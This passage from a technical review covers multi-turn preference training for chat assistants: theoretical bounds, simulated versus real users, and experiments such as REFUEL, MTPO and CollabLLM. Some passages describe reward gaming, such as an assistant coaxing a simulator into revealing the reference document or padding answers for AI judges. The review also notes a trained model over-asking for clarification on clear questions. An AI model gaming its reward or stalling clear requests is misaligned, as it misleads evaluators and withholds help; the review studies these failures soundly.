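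*H* is the number of turns and *V*_max is the largest possible total reward. The exponential factor appears because it is hard to infer the size of a difference from a near-certain preference. The factor is about 7 if people prefer the best dialogue to the worst 73% of the time, and about 400 if they do so 95% of the time.

The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A reward model might overrate the first half of every dialogue and underrate the second half by the same amount, and still predict every total correctly. But if many dialogues pass through the same situation with different beginnings and different endings, these errors can't cancel in all of them, so the model's estimates for each part have to be consistent.

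Conversations rarely meet this condition. The situation at each turn is the whole text so far, and two dialogues that have diverged almost never reach the same text again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model's state contains everything written before, *C*_step is essentially the same as *C*_dialogue. In the example, *C*_step rises from 2 to 1,024, so the bound requires 512 times as many pairs. Real assistants choose among far more than two replies, so the theorem alone gives little reassurance about dialogue data.

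In practice, a reward model generalizes across related histories. It may learn that forgetting a stated need is bad whether the city is Lisbon or Rome. Ren and Xie (2026) extend this work in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* and note that theorists can replace the strict ratio with one based only on the distinctions a model can make. For developers, this suggests collecting dialogues from several models and including some with good openings and bad endings, and some with the reverse. Restarting from the same history, as REFUEL does, also gives several endings to one beginning.

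Even with good coverage, learning from whole-dialogue labels can take more dialogues than learning from per-turn labels. Ren and Xie show that, with one numerical score per dialogue, the number of dialogues needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as *H*⁴/ε² in the worst case. The corresponding lower bound with a score for every turn is *H*³/ε². Preferences between dialogues have the same dependence on *H* as whole-dialogue scores if we treat the preference model's constants as fixed. For ten-turn dialogues, this scaling means whole-dialogue labels require roughly ten times as many conversations as per-turn labels. The number of *labels* grows at the same rate in both cases, because scoring every turn requires *H* labels per dialogue. The extra expense comes from holding the conversations, which the cost figures above suggest accounts for more than half the price of a new pair.

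These results also apply to a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems where a model that gathers its own data during training can learn efficiently from feedback given at every step but not from feedback given only at the end.

The assumption that rewards add up matters too. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step is right, such as a booking that needs the correct date, city, name and payment. If the data policy gets each step right half the time, nearly all its dialogues fail, and their labels don't show how close they came. The number of dialogues that any method needs may then grow as 2^*H*. Their lower bound is 256 dialogues for ten steps and about 262,000 for twenty. A rater who may only report success or failure would call nearly every pair a tie. Asking which failed attempt came closer would recover some of this information,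 if the rater can see where each one went wrong.

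## Who supplies the user's side of the dialogue

In last-turn training, the log already contains every user message the model needs, but not when the model also writes the earlier replies. Suppose the Rome plan in a stored conversation is followed by the user's correction, "No, I'm going to Lisbon." If the model in training asks "Which city will you be in?" instead, the correction no longer fits, and the log contains no answer to the new question. Developers can write the user's messages in advance, have a language model play the user, or learn from how real users reacted to a deployed chatbot.

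### Messages written in advance

With a fixed question list, the developer sends the same user messages in the same order, whatever the assistant replies. The model still writes every assistant turn, so it trains on histories that contain its own text. A list such as "Plan three days in Lisbon", "Make the second day cheaper" and "Now fit it on one page" can teach it to revise its own plan without losing earlier details. Such lists also suit multi-turn DPO, because the next user message is known in advance.

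However, the model can't learn to ask a good question from a fixed list of user messages, because its replies don't affect what the user says next. If a later message gives the city anyway, the model loses no information by guessing, as in Chatbot Arena. If no message gives the city, asking only wastes a turn. The follow-ups also have to be general enough to make sense after almost any reply. "Move the museum to Friday" doesn't work if the plan has no museum. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of simulated users, criticises MT-Bench and similar tests because their pre-written user messages lead to unnatural, shallow conversations.

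### How a simulator's errors add up

A simulated user can respond to whatever the assistant writes, but it may not respond as a real person would. Theorem 3.2 of *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* limits how much this can distort the measured quality of a policy π. It compares the policy's expected total reward with real users, *J*_real, and with the simulator, *J*_sim. If *U* again gives the probability of each user message, the simulator's error at turn *i* is

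$$\delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{(h,y)\sim\text{real}} \sum_u \big|U_{\text{real}}(u\mid h,y) - U_{\text{sim}}(u\mid h,y)\big|$$

where the histories *h* and replies *y* come from dialogues with real users. The theorem is then

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

The proof is like the one for history mismatch, except that the assistant is now the same on both sides. Its replies therefore can't widen the gap between real and simulated histories, and each user message widens it by at most δ_i. As before, the weights disappear if only the final reply earns a reward. With ten assistant turns and an error of 0.02 in each of the nine user messages between them, the bound is then 0.18 *R*_max.

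The bound is hard to use as an estimate, because δ compares exact messages. A simulator that always writes "Lisbon, please" where real users write "lisbon" has the largest possible error, 2, although the assistant learns the same thing from both. The bound also applies to one policy at a time. Training favours replies that score well with the simulator, so it can steer dialogues towards situations that the simulator gets wrong. The error measured before training may then be much lower than the error after it.

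### Training with and without calibration

The same paper tested this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, as the assistant. In MATH-Chat, the assistant tutors a simulated student through a hard problem, and an AI judge marks the final answer right or wrong. In MediumDocEdit-Chat, it revises a document for a simulated user whose requests are vague, and a BLEU score measures how many word sequences the final document shares with a reference text. The reward depended only on these results, and the training used no preferences.

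The static version learned from stored histories. The two interactive versions held dialogues of up to seven rounds with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct simulating the user. For the calibrated version, the researchers first fine-tuned this simulator to predict the user's messages in stored dialogues.

| Training | MATH-Chat, accuracy | Document editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Static histories | 85.0% | 33.8 |
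| Uncalibrated simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Training with the uncalibrated simulator improved the assistant's performance on maths but left its editing score 6.1 points below the untrained model's. Its average output on editing also grew from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens. The paper attributes such failures to simulators that accept poor work or reveal the answer too early. Revealing the answer may be the more serious problem here, because the reward doesn't depend on the simulator's approval. The simulator can see the reference document, so an assistant that gets it to reveal parts of the text would score well in training but worse with a user who reveals less.

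Calibration repaired the damage, but its other advantages are less certain. The calibrated version beat static training by 0.8 points on editing and the uncalibrated version by 2.2 points on maths, and both gaps are within the variation between the three runs.

The paper says it calibrated the simulator on real human interactions, but according to its appendix, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, played the user in all 17,888 calibration dialogues. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final tests and judged the maths answers, so the small simulator had learned to imitate the test user. The results support the idea that training works better when the simulated user resembles the user the assistant will later meet, but they don't show that calibration made the simulator more like a person.

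### How closely simulated users resemble people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both played customers in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests how an assistant handles requests to an airline or a shop. The simulated customers were generally easier to serve. They gave more details at once, stayed polite and complained less about mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The assistant, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

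The researchers combined behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic users, and realism was hard to achieve with instructions. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a customer description based on habits they had observed in people, it became more humanlike in some of its habits, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

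Simulators can also rate an assistant more generously than people do, which matters when a developer uses the simulated user to supply the preferences too. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did, by more than half the length of the rating scale.

For training, a simulated user should be judged mainly by whether people prefer the resulting assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the simulated user they talked to. Two AI judges scored each finished dialogue, and reinforcement learning used the average score as the reward. Some simulators were a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on user messages from WildChat, a dataset of over a million real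 conversations with ChatGPT.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant, AI judges | Win rate over the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play with an assigned personality | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The AI judges compared assistants on single replies to real conversations from WildBench, a test built from WildChat. In the human study, 283 participants worked on a writing task with two assistants and chose between the assistants' replies at every turn. Their choices showed no reliable benefit from training with the basic role-playing simulator. In a direct comparison, they preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 57.3% of the time.

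Testing with the basic role-playing simulator used in training would have hidden this difference. When that simulator played the user, the training judges gave the assistant trained with it 88.5 out of 100 and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5. Using a larger model improved the fine-tuned simulator but did not significantly improve the role-playing one. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained assistant 75.0% of the time.

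But fine-tuning on ordinary chat doesn't produce a good simulator for every task. UserLM-8B, another model trained on WildChat users, scored only 62.0 on the index Zhou and colleagues used. They suspect such models struggle to follow detailed instructions for playing a particular customer.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, start from a simulator fine-tuned on real users and train it further to avoid detection. Their data come from Ash, a mental health chatbot whose users had agreed to the use of their conversations for research. Each round has four steps:

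1. The simulator holds new conversations with chatbots.
2. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell these conversations from real ones. After each user message, it estimates the probability *p_t* that the conversation is real.
3. Each simulated message gets a reward for making the conversation look more real:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

4. At the points with the lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternative messages. DPO then trains it to prefer the best alternative to the worst, provided the best has a positive reward and the worst a negative one.

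The alternatives follow the same history, so this is ordinary single-turn DPO with the user and the assistant swapped. Before the first round, members of the research team could pick the real conversation from a pair 67% of the time. After three rounds, they could do so only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The simulator also became better at predicting which of 14 chatbot versions caused more problems, such as poor responses to a distressed user. GPT-5 identified the problems in real and simulated conversations. The correlation between the real and simulated problem rates rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds and was 0.78 after three. With only 14 chatbots, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

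The discriminator still detected differences that people missed. After two rounds, it was right 76.2% of the time by the tenth turn. If real and simulated conversations are equally common, an accuracy of *a* implies that their distributions differ by at least 4*a* − 2 on the scale used in Theorem 3.2. Here, that minimum is 1.05. For a reward between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 rules nothing out, so the theorem offers no guarantee even for a simulator that nearly fools people.

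Zhu and colleagues used the simulator for testing and left training an assistant with it to future work. Training would raise a further difficulty, because logs contain only reactions to what past chatbots wrote. If the new assistant asks a question that those chatbots never asked, the simulator has no real answers to imitate. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator must stay realistic as the assistant changes, and suggest retraining it repeatedly or restarting short simulated dialogues from real conversations.

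### Learning from what real users wrote next

A chatbot's logs contain real users' reactions but only one continuation of each conversation, so they provide no paired dialogues. Three recent methods use the user's next message as evidence about the reply before it, then train the model to give a better reply to the same conversation history. All three draw on WildChat.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages. In about 27%, the user sought a better answer by giving feedback, such as a correction or an added detail, and only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. When a user gave feedback, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used it to rewrite the reply, and the rewrite became the preferred response. For requests without feedback, the model wrote 64 replies, and a reward model picked the best and worst using a "persona", a summary of the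 user's past conversations. The researchers trained on both kinds of pair with DPO. They added the persona to the instruction for both responses in a pair, so the offset still cancels.

The rewrites came from the conversations of 1,268 users. OpenAI's o3, acting as the judge, preferred the original Llama's replies to ChatGPT's logged ones 32.5% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training with persona-based rewards. Ten people each judged 50 turns and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, respectively.

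Most of the improvement didn't depend on the users' feedback. Training on new replies that the model wrote without seeing the feedback raised the score from 32.5% to 46.3%. Filtering mattered more than the feedback, as the gain from rewrites was 23.4 points when a reward model removed poor examples and only 2.5 points without it. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's logged replies with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so a user may be complaining about a mistake that Llama didn't make.

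*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs from conversations with real users. GPT-4 first labelled about 89,000 conversations, of which 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. In each pair, the losing response is a reply that disappointed the user, and the winning response is a new reply from the current model. After training on these pairs with DPO, the model generates new winning responses for the next round, while the losing ones stay the same. The method needs no reward model, but it doesn't check that the new reply is better.

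Training on about 11,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after correction for length. AI models judged both tests, and much of the 8.9-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 may have come from the judge favoring longer answers. The method also worked when the losing responses came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that was scored by GPT-4 and contains no user complaints. WildBench scores then rose by 2.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 when the method used real complaints. It is therefore unclear how much the users' dissatisfaction contributed.

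Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't write a second response at all. Their method is called self-distillation policy optimization. The model computes the probability of each token *y_i* in the logged reply twice, once from the history *x* alone and once with the user's next message *o* added to the prompt. The difference between the logarithms serves as the token's advantage:

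$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In one example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training makes it less likely to produce them. If the next message is unrelated, such as a sum to calculate, nearly all the advantages are close to zero.

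The researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 conversations selected for signs of feedback. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, again judged by an AI, rose by 0.9 to 8.2 points. Qwen3-8B went from 49.3% to 51.9%. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, it reached 50.7%, but its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's logged replies cut its win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the gains didn't come from copying those replies.

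### What the next message leaves out

The next message often contains information the assistant didn't have, so self-distillation and the rewriting method can both penalise a good question for getting a useful answer. Suppose the assistant asks which city the user will visit, and the user answers "Lisbon, with my mother, who can't manage stairs." A model that has seen that answer has little reason to ask the question. If the question's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.02, self-distillation gives it a total advantage of log(0.02/0.5) = −3.2 and makes the model less likely to ask next time. The rewriting method carries a similar risk because it counts added clarification as feedback. It could replace the question with a Lisbon plan and teach the model to prefer that plan before it knows the city.

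Wang and colleagues also show the model the complaint when it writes the winning reply. A version given only the original request did almost as well. This version can't use information from the user's later message, but it still relies on GPT-4 to recognise a complaint correctly.

The three methods also miss users who leave. Kleine Buening and colleagues began with about 20,000 conversations and dropped about 6,000 that had no follow-up message. Some of those users presumably got what they wanted, while others gave up, and the log looks the same in both cases. Suppose a curt refusal makes 60 out of 100 users leave and 10 complain, while a slightly flawed plan makes 30 complain and none leave. Training on complaints would then penalize the plan three times as often as the refusal.

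People who stay and complain aren't a random sample either. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough past conversations and meaningful feedback. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages in WildChat tried a request again with feedback, so persistent users supply a large share of the corrections. Complaints also cover only the faults that users notice. Someone may thank the assistant for a well-written plan and only later, in Lisbon, discover that the route has stairs. Users may also encourage misleading or unsafe replies, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish such feedback from harmless feedback.

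## Whole-dialogue against single-turn training in experiments

Researchers can use a simulated user to train one copy of a model on whole dialogues and another on single turns, then compare their conversations. In 2024, Shani et al. and Gao et al. published early tests of this kind on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and whole-dialogue training did better in both. Later studies have extended the comparison to social role-play, counselling and writing, and one of them asked people as well as AI models to judge the results.

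### Tutoring dialogues

To test MTPO, Shani and colleagues created a task called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher has to explain a topic without knowing how the student likes to learn. For instance, one student wants class discussion and becomes anxious in lectures, while another prefers hands-on activities. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote example conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned small T5 models on them to play the teacher and the student. Gemini also supplied the preferences by reading pairs of finished conversations and choosing the one with better teaching, which its instructions described as clear, enthusiastic and open to questions.

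The main single-turn baseline learned from pairs of replies to the same conversation history. The labelling model had to choose the reply with the better effect on the whole conversation, without seeing what came next. Gemini then compared 1,000 test conversations from each trained teacher. The MTPO results are for the variant MTPO-τ.

| Comparison, judged by Gemini Ultra | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
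|---|---|---|
| Single-turn training beats the starting model | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Whole-dialogue training with a reward model beats single-turn training | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO, which uses a preference model, beats single-turn training | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO beats whole-dialogue training with a reward model | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The paper reports the reverse of the 95.1% comparison as 6.9%, so the correct figure may be 93.1%. Whole-dialogue training had a much larger advantage with the 3-billion-parameter model, but single-turn training also improved that model less, so part of the wider gap comes from a weaker baseline.

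A second baseline also compared two replies to one history, but continued both conversations to the end before choosing between them. It nearly tied with the first baseline, as the teacher trained on immediate judgements won 51.5% of the time. The judge was Flan-T5 XL, a smaller model that the researchers used for a wider set of comparisons. If raters' main difficulty were that they can't see later effects, the labels from continued conversations should have been clearly better. Whole-dialogue training with a reward model beat the two baselines by almost the same margin, winning 60.1% of the time against immediate judgements and 59.2% against judgements of the continued conversations.

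Shani and colleagues suggest that labels based on old continuations become wrong as training changes the model. If so, much of the advantage may come from generating new dialogues during training, and less from judging whole dialogues, but their experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Some of Flan-T5's results look inconsistent. Single-turn training beat the starting model 83.6% of the time and whole-dialogue training with a reward model beat it only 78.8% of the time, yet whole-dialogue training won 60.1% of direct comparisons between the two. If each method had a single Bradley-Terry score, the first two win rates would imply that whole-dialogue training wins only about 42% of those comparisons. The results don't form a cycle, because whole-dialogue training beat single-turn training and both beat the starting model.

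Ordinary preferences can also produce this pattern. Suppose one method always holds dialogues worth 5 points, while another's are worth 6 points 60% of the time and 1 point otherwise. The starting model always scores 3. The variable method beats the steady one 60% of the time, but it also beats the starting model only 60% of the time, while the steady method always beats the starting model. Because a single score per dialogue is enough to explain the pattern, the results are not evidence for the cyclic preferences that motivate MTPO.

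The researchers also trained a T5 model to sell cars to a simulated customer, measuring success by the sale price. This test has no single-turn baseline, so it can't show whether whole-dialogue training is better. It does show how much information preferences between dialogues lose compared with the price. Reinforcement learning on the price reached an average score of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 when it learned only which of two dialogues was better. When both methods learned from a stored set of preferences, MTPO with a preference model reached 58.6 and reinforcement learning with a reward model reached 53.2. The preferences in this test followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so cyclic preferences can't explain the preference model's advantage. Shani and colleagues suggest that this model may generalise better to new dialogues.

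### Separating on-policy data from long-term rewards

Gao and colleagues designed their baselines to separate the effects that the tutoring study mixes. They trained Llama-3-8B-it, an open chat model, on prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks and general chat. Llama-3.1-70B-it simulated the user, and ArmoRM, an existing reward model, scored the dialogues. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's five-turn dialogues with the starting model's on 500 test prompts.

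The most useful baselines use REBEL, an earlier single-turn method with the same squared-error loss as REFUEL. They differ from REFUEL only in their training data and in how much of the dialogue the reward covers.

| Method | Histories | Compared replies | Reward covers | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, offline | Stored | Stored | Dialogue up to the reply | 46.7% |
| REBEL, mixed | Stored | Current model's | Dialogue up to the reply | 51.5% |
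| REBEL, on-policy | Current model's | Current model's | Dialogue up to the reply | 54.2% |
| REBEL, mixed, long-term | Stored | Current model's | Finished dialogue | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | Current model's | Current model's | Finished dialogue | 56.6% |

REFUEL's win rate is 9.9 points higher than that of offline last-turn training. On-policy REBEL, which also trains only the last turn, gains 7.5 of those points by using on-policy data. Comparing the current model's own replies adds 4.8 points, and also using histories the model wrote itself adds 2.7. REFUEL gains the remaining 2.4 points by counting the rest of the dialogue, which adds a similar 2.7 points when the histories are stored ones.

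History mismatch may account for less than the full 2.7 points, because the training dialogues also became longer. One-turn dialogues made up 76.9% of the offline data, 53.9% of the mixed data and 20% of the on-policy data, while the test dialogues all had five turns. A model trained on more long dialogues might do better on the test regardless of who wrote the histories. The effect of long-term rewards is easier to isolate, since on-policy REBEL and REFUEL used the same mix of lengths.

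All these gaps are small for a test of this size. A win rate near 55% from 500 dialogues has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, and averaging over five turns of the same dialogues reduces it only somewhat. But the direction is consistent across algorithms. With DPO, self-written histories added 2.0 points and long-term rewards added 1.1. With RLOO, a simple reinforcement-learning method, they added 3.7 and 5.9 points respectively.

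REFUEL's advantage appears only after the opening turns:

| Win rate over the starting model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, mixed | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| REBEL, on-policy | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| REFUEL | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-it, not trained further | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |

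Mixed REBEL did best of the trained models on the first turn but fell below the starting model by the fourth. If REFUEL chooses replies for their effects on later turns, one might expect it to do worse on the first turn, because a judge who sees only that turn can't reward those effects.

More training on late replies can't explain REFUEL's better results on later turns. Because of how REFUEL picks restart turns, only 4% of its training pairs compare fifth replies, while 46% compare first replies. On-policy REBEL's training pairs are split evenly, with 20% for each turn. REFUEL still did slightly better on turn 5, although the 0.8-point gap amounts to four dialogues out of 500.

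The paper also reports that the 8-billion-parameter REFUEL model outperformed Llama-3.1-70B-it in long dialogues. It did so at turns 4 and 5, judged by each model's win rate against REFUEL's starting model rather than by direct comparison. Over all five turns, the larger model won 61.2% of its comparisons and REFUEL won 56.6%. The newer Llama-3.1-8B-it won 55.4% without REFUEL training, so upgrading the starting model would have brought nearly the same improvement.

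In a second set of tests, the user's questions came from stored dialogues and stayed the same whatever the model replied. A different reward model supplied the scores, and GPT-4 judged whole dialogues.

| Win rate over the starting model, pre-set questions | Anthropic HH | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, mixed | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| REBEL, on-policy | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| REBEL, mixed, long-term | 78.6% | 34.4% |
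| REFUEL | 82.8% | 79.6% |

On UltraInteract, REFUEL's lead over on-policy REBEL was larger here than with a simulated user. Better questions from the model can't have caused this, so REFUEL's model must have learned to write replies that improved its own later answers or that GPT-4 preferred for some other reason. Using long-term rewards with stored histories gave 34.4%, so counting later effects does not guarantee improvement.

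The test with a simulated user is also weak evidence about clarifying questions. Llama-3.1-70B-it, which played the user, was told to read the dialogue and think of the next question. It had no hidden goal, such as planning a trip to Lisbon with someone who can't manage stairs, so the assistant had little to gain by asking about the user's needs.

### Social role-play

Ma and colleagues compared segment-level DPO with ordinary DPO on SOTOPIA, a set of social role-play tasks. They started from a Llama-3.1-8B model already trained to imitate dialogues by GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o supplied the preferences and also scored the results, from 0 to 10 for reaching the goal and from −5 to 5 for the relationship between the characters.

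The DPO baseline used the same 1,019 pairs but compared only the first turn at which the two dialogues differed. ETO and DMPO, which compare whole dialogues, used the same losing dialogues but sampled new winning ones from the beginning.

| Goal score / relationship score | Partner: a copy of the agent | Partner: GPT-4o | Partner: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.81 / 3.05 | 7.53 / 2.78 | 7.18 / 2.59 |
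| DPO | 7.95 / 3.28 | 7.80 / 2.97 | 7.32 / 2.70 |
| ETO | 8.29 / 3.39 | 8.02 / 3.03 | 7.38 / 2.56 |
| DMPO | 8.28 / 3.37 | 8.00 / 2.98 | 7.41 / 2.54 |
| Segment-level DPO | 8.56 / 3.69 | 8.13 / 3.16 | 7.53 / 2.71 |

Segment-level DPO had the highest score in every column, but its lead over DPO depended on the partner. When the agent talked with a copy of itself, the lead on the goal score was 0.61 points, though part of this may come from the partner being more cooperative, since it had received the same training. With GPT-4o, which also played the partner in some of the training dialogues, the lead was 0.33. With GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, it was 0.21 for the goal and only 0.01 for the relationship. ETO and DMPO had lower relationship scores than DPO with that partner. These figures come from a single test run, though Ma and colleagues say that repeated scores were stable.

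The advantage over DPO also appeared with Mistral, another open model, at 0.35 points in conversations with a copy and 0.31 with GPT-4o.

Comparing more turns helped only up to a point. When the model talked with a copy of itself, the goal score rose from 7.95 with one turn to 8.40 with three, then fell to 8.34 with five. Using every turn after the faulty one gave 8.19. This fits the idea that irrelevant turns add noise, and suggests that the few turns after an important reply contain most of the useful information, at least in these scenarios.

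The study also included a model trained only to imitate the winning dialogues. Its average score over all columns was 5.17, compared with 5.16 before preference training, so imitating good examples without contrasting them with bad ones made almost no difference. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) reports a related result for models that ask users about their preferences. The researchers sampled ten conversations per task with a simulated user and trained with DPO on the best and the worst. The best was the one after which an untrained model was most likely to write a reference answer. GPT-4 compared the final answers, and the researchers report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods. But the main competitor learned by imitating the best conversations, so this result supports learning from contrasts and doesn't test whole dialogues against single turns.

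### Looking ahead in counselling

Preference Tree Optimization tests later effects more directly. Baruch and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B as a counsellor with and without a look-ahead of five messages. GPT-3.5 played the patients, supplied the preferences, and scored 96 test conversations after each round of training. It scored them with two questionnaires, one on satisfaction with the session and one on the working alliance, meaning the relationship between counsellor and patient.

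| Average score | Starting model | Best model without look-ahead | Best model with look-ahead | *p*-value for the effect of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questionnaires | 3.45 | 3.78 | 3.98 | 0.08 |
| Session satisfaction | 3.52 | 3.97 | 4.19 | 0.21 |
| Working alliance | 3.39 | 3.59 | 3.78 | 0.03 |

Both kinds of training clearly improved on the starting model. The extra benefit of look-ahead was statistically significant only on the working alliance questionnaire, which is an odd measure for an AI counsellor because its items include whether the therapist shared its feelings and let the patient know when it was happy or sad.

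The size of the gap depends on which round's models are compared. Without look-ahead, scores peaked in the fourth round and then declined, and the table uses the model from that peak. After the seventh round, the gap between the two versions was 0.42, about four times its standard error. Look-ahead also gave the higher average in each of the seven rounds, though these aren't independent tests because each round starts from the previous round's model. Look-ahead may therefore help mainly by keeping repeated training from making the model worse. Baruch and colleagues leave open whether it offers an advantage in this kind of task.

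Wu, Viano and colleagues saw little benefit from comparing full conversations, so simulating the rest of a dialogue is evidently not always worthwhile.

### What people thought of CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) provide rare evidence from people in *CollabLLM*. They wanted assistants to find out what users need instead of just carrying out a vague request. For each possible reply, their method runs three simulations of up to two further turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and averages the scores. The score combines task success with an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. High-scoring replies become the preferred ones in DPO. Both replies in a pair answer the same history, as in REFUEL.

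The researchers applied this to Llama-3.1-8B and tested the resulting model, CollabLLM, with 201 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of CollabLLM, the original Llama, or the original Llama with instructions to be proactive and ask questions, without knowing which. Participants first answered a few short questions about their topic to form a rough idea of what they wanted, then exchanged at least eight turns with the assistant. They rated the conversation every three turns, and at the end rated the document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10.

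| Result | Original Llama | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document "very good" | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

CollabLLM's users also finished 10.4% faster than those with the original model and 15.6% faster than those with the proactive version. Since conversations took 28 minutes on average, they saved three to five minutes. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while ratings of the other two assistants rose. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". Another complained that it asked for information they had already given.

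The paper's headline figure is a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction, which matches the percentage-point difference between the shares of people who rated their document "very good". The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people, and with groups that small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0 to 35 points. The difference in engagement is somewhat more certain, at 21 points with an interval of about 4 to 39.

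The human test showed that people liked CollabLLM better than the model it started from. It didn't include a version trained on single-turn rewards, so it doesn't show that the multi-turn rewards were the reason. The paper's evidence for that comes from a simulated test of document editing, where GPT-4o-mini played the user and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the interaction. Rewards that covered one to three further turns led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than rewards for the immediate reply.

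In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains code that also removes common words, which the user didn't want, and another asks about the requirements first. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. The reward with two or three turns of look-ahead was much higher for the question, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

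Asking more questions also has a drawback. On Abg-CoQA, which tests ambiguous and unambiguous questions about a text, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 52.8% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it also failed to answer directly in 27.7% of the unambiguous cases, up from 9.6%. At these rates, CollabLLM chooses the right action more often than the original only if at least a third of the questions are ambiguous. Beam had the same tendency and needed Reflection to correct it.

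### Other explanations for the differences

The following table shows the closest comparison in each study to a test of whole-dialogue against single-turn training.

| Study and task | Compared with | Preferences or scores | User | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues, tutoring | Single-turn preferences | Gemini Ultra | Fine-tuned T5 | Gemini Ultra | Won 72% (small model) and 95% (larger model) |
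| Gao and colleagues, reasoning and chat | On-policy last-turn training | ArmoRM | Llama-3.1-70B-it | GPT-4 | 56.6% against 54.2%, both measured against the starting model |
| Ma and colleagues, social role-play | DPO on one turn | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Goal score of 8.13 against 7.80 |
| Baruch and colleagues, counselling | The same method without look-ahead | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 3.98 against 3.78, *p* = 0.08 |
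| Wu, Galley and colleagues, writing | The original model | Task scores and an AI judge | GPT-4o-mini in training, people in the test | The same people | 57% against 39% rated their document "very good" |
| Dou and Liu, asking about preferences | Imitation of the best conversations | Probability of a reference answer | A language model | GPT-4 | 9.32% improvement |

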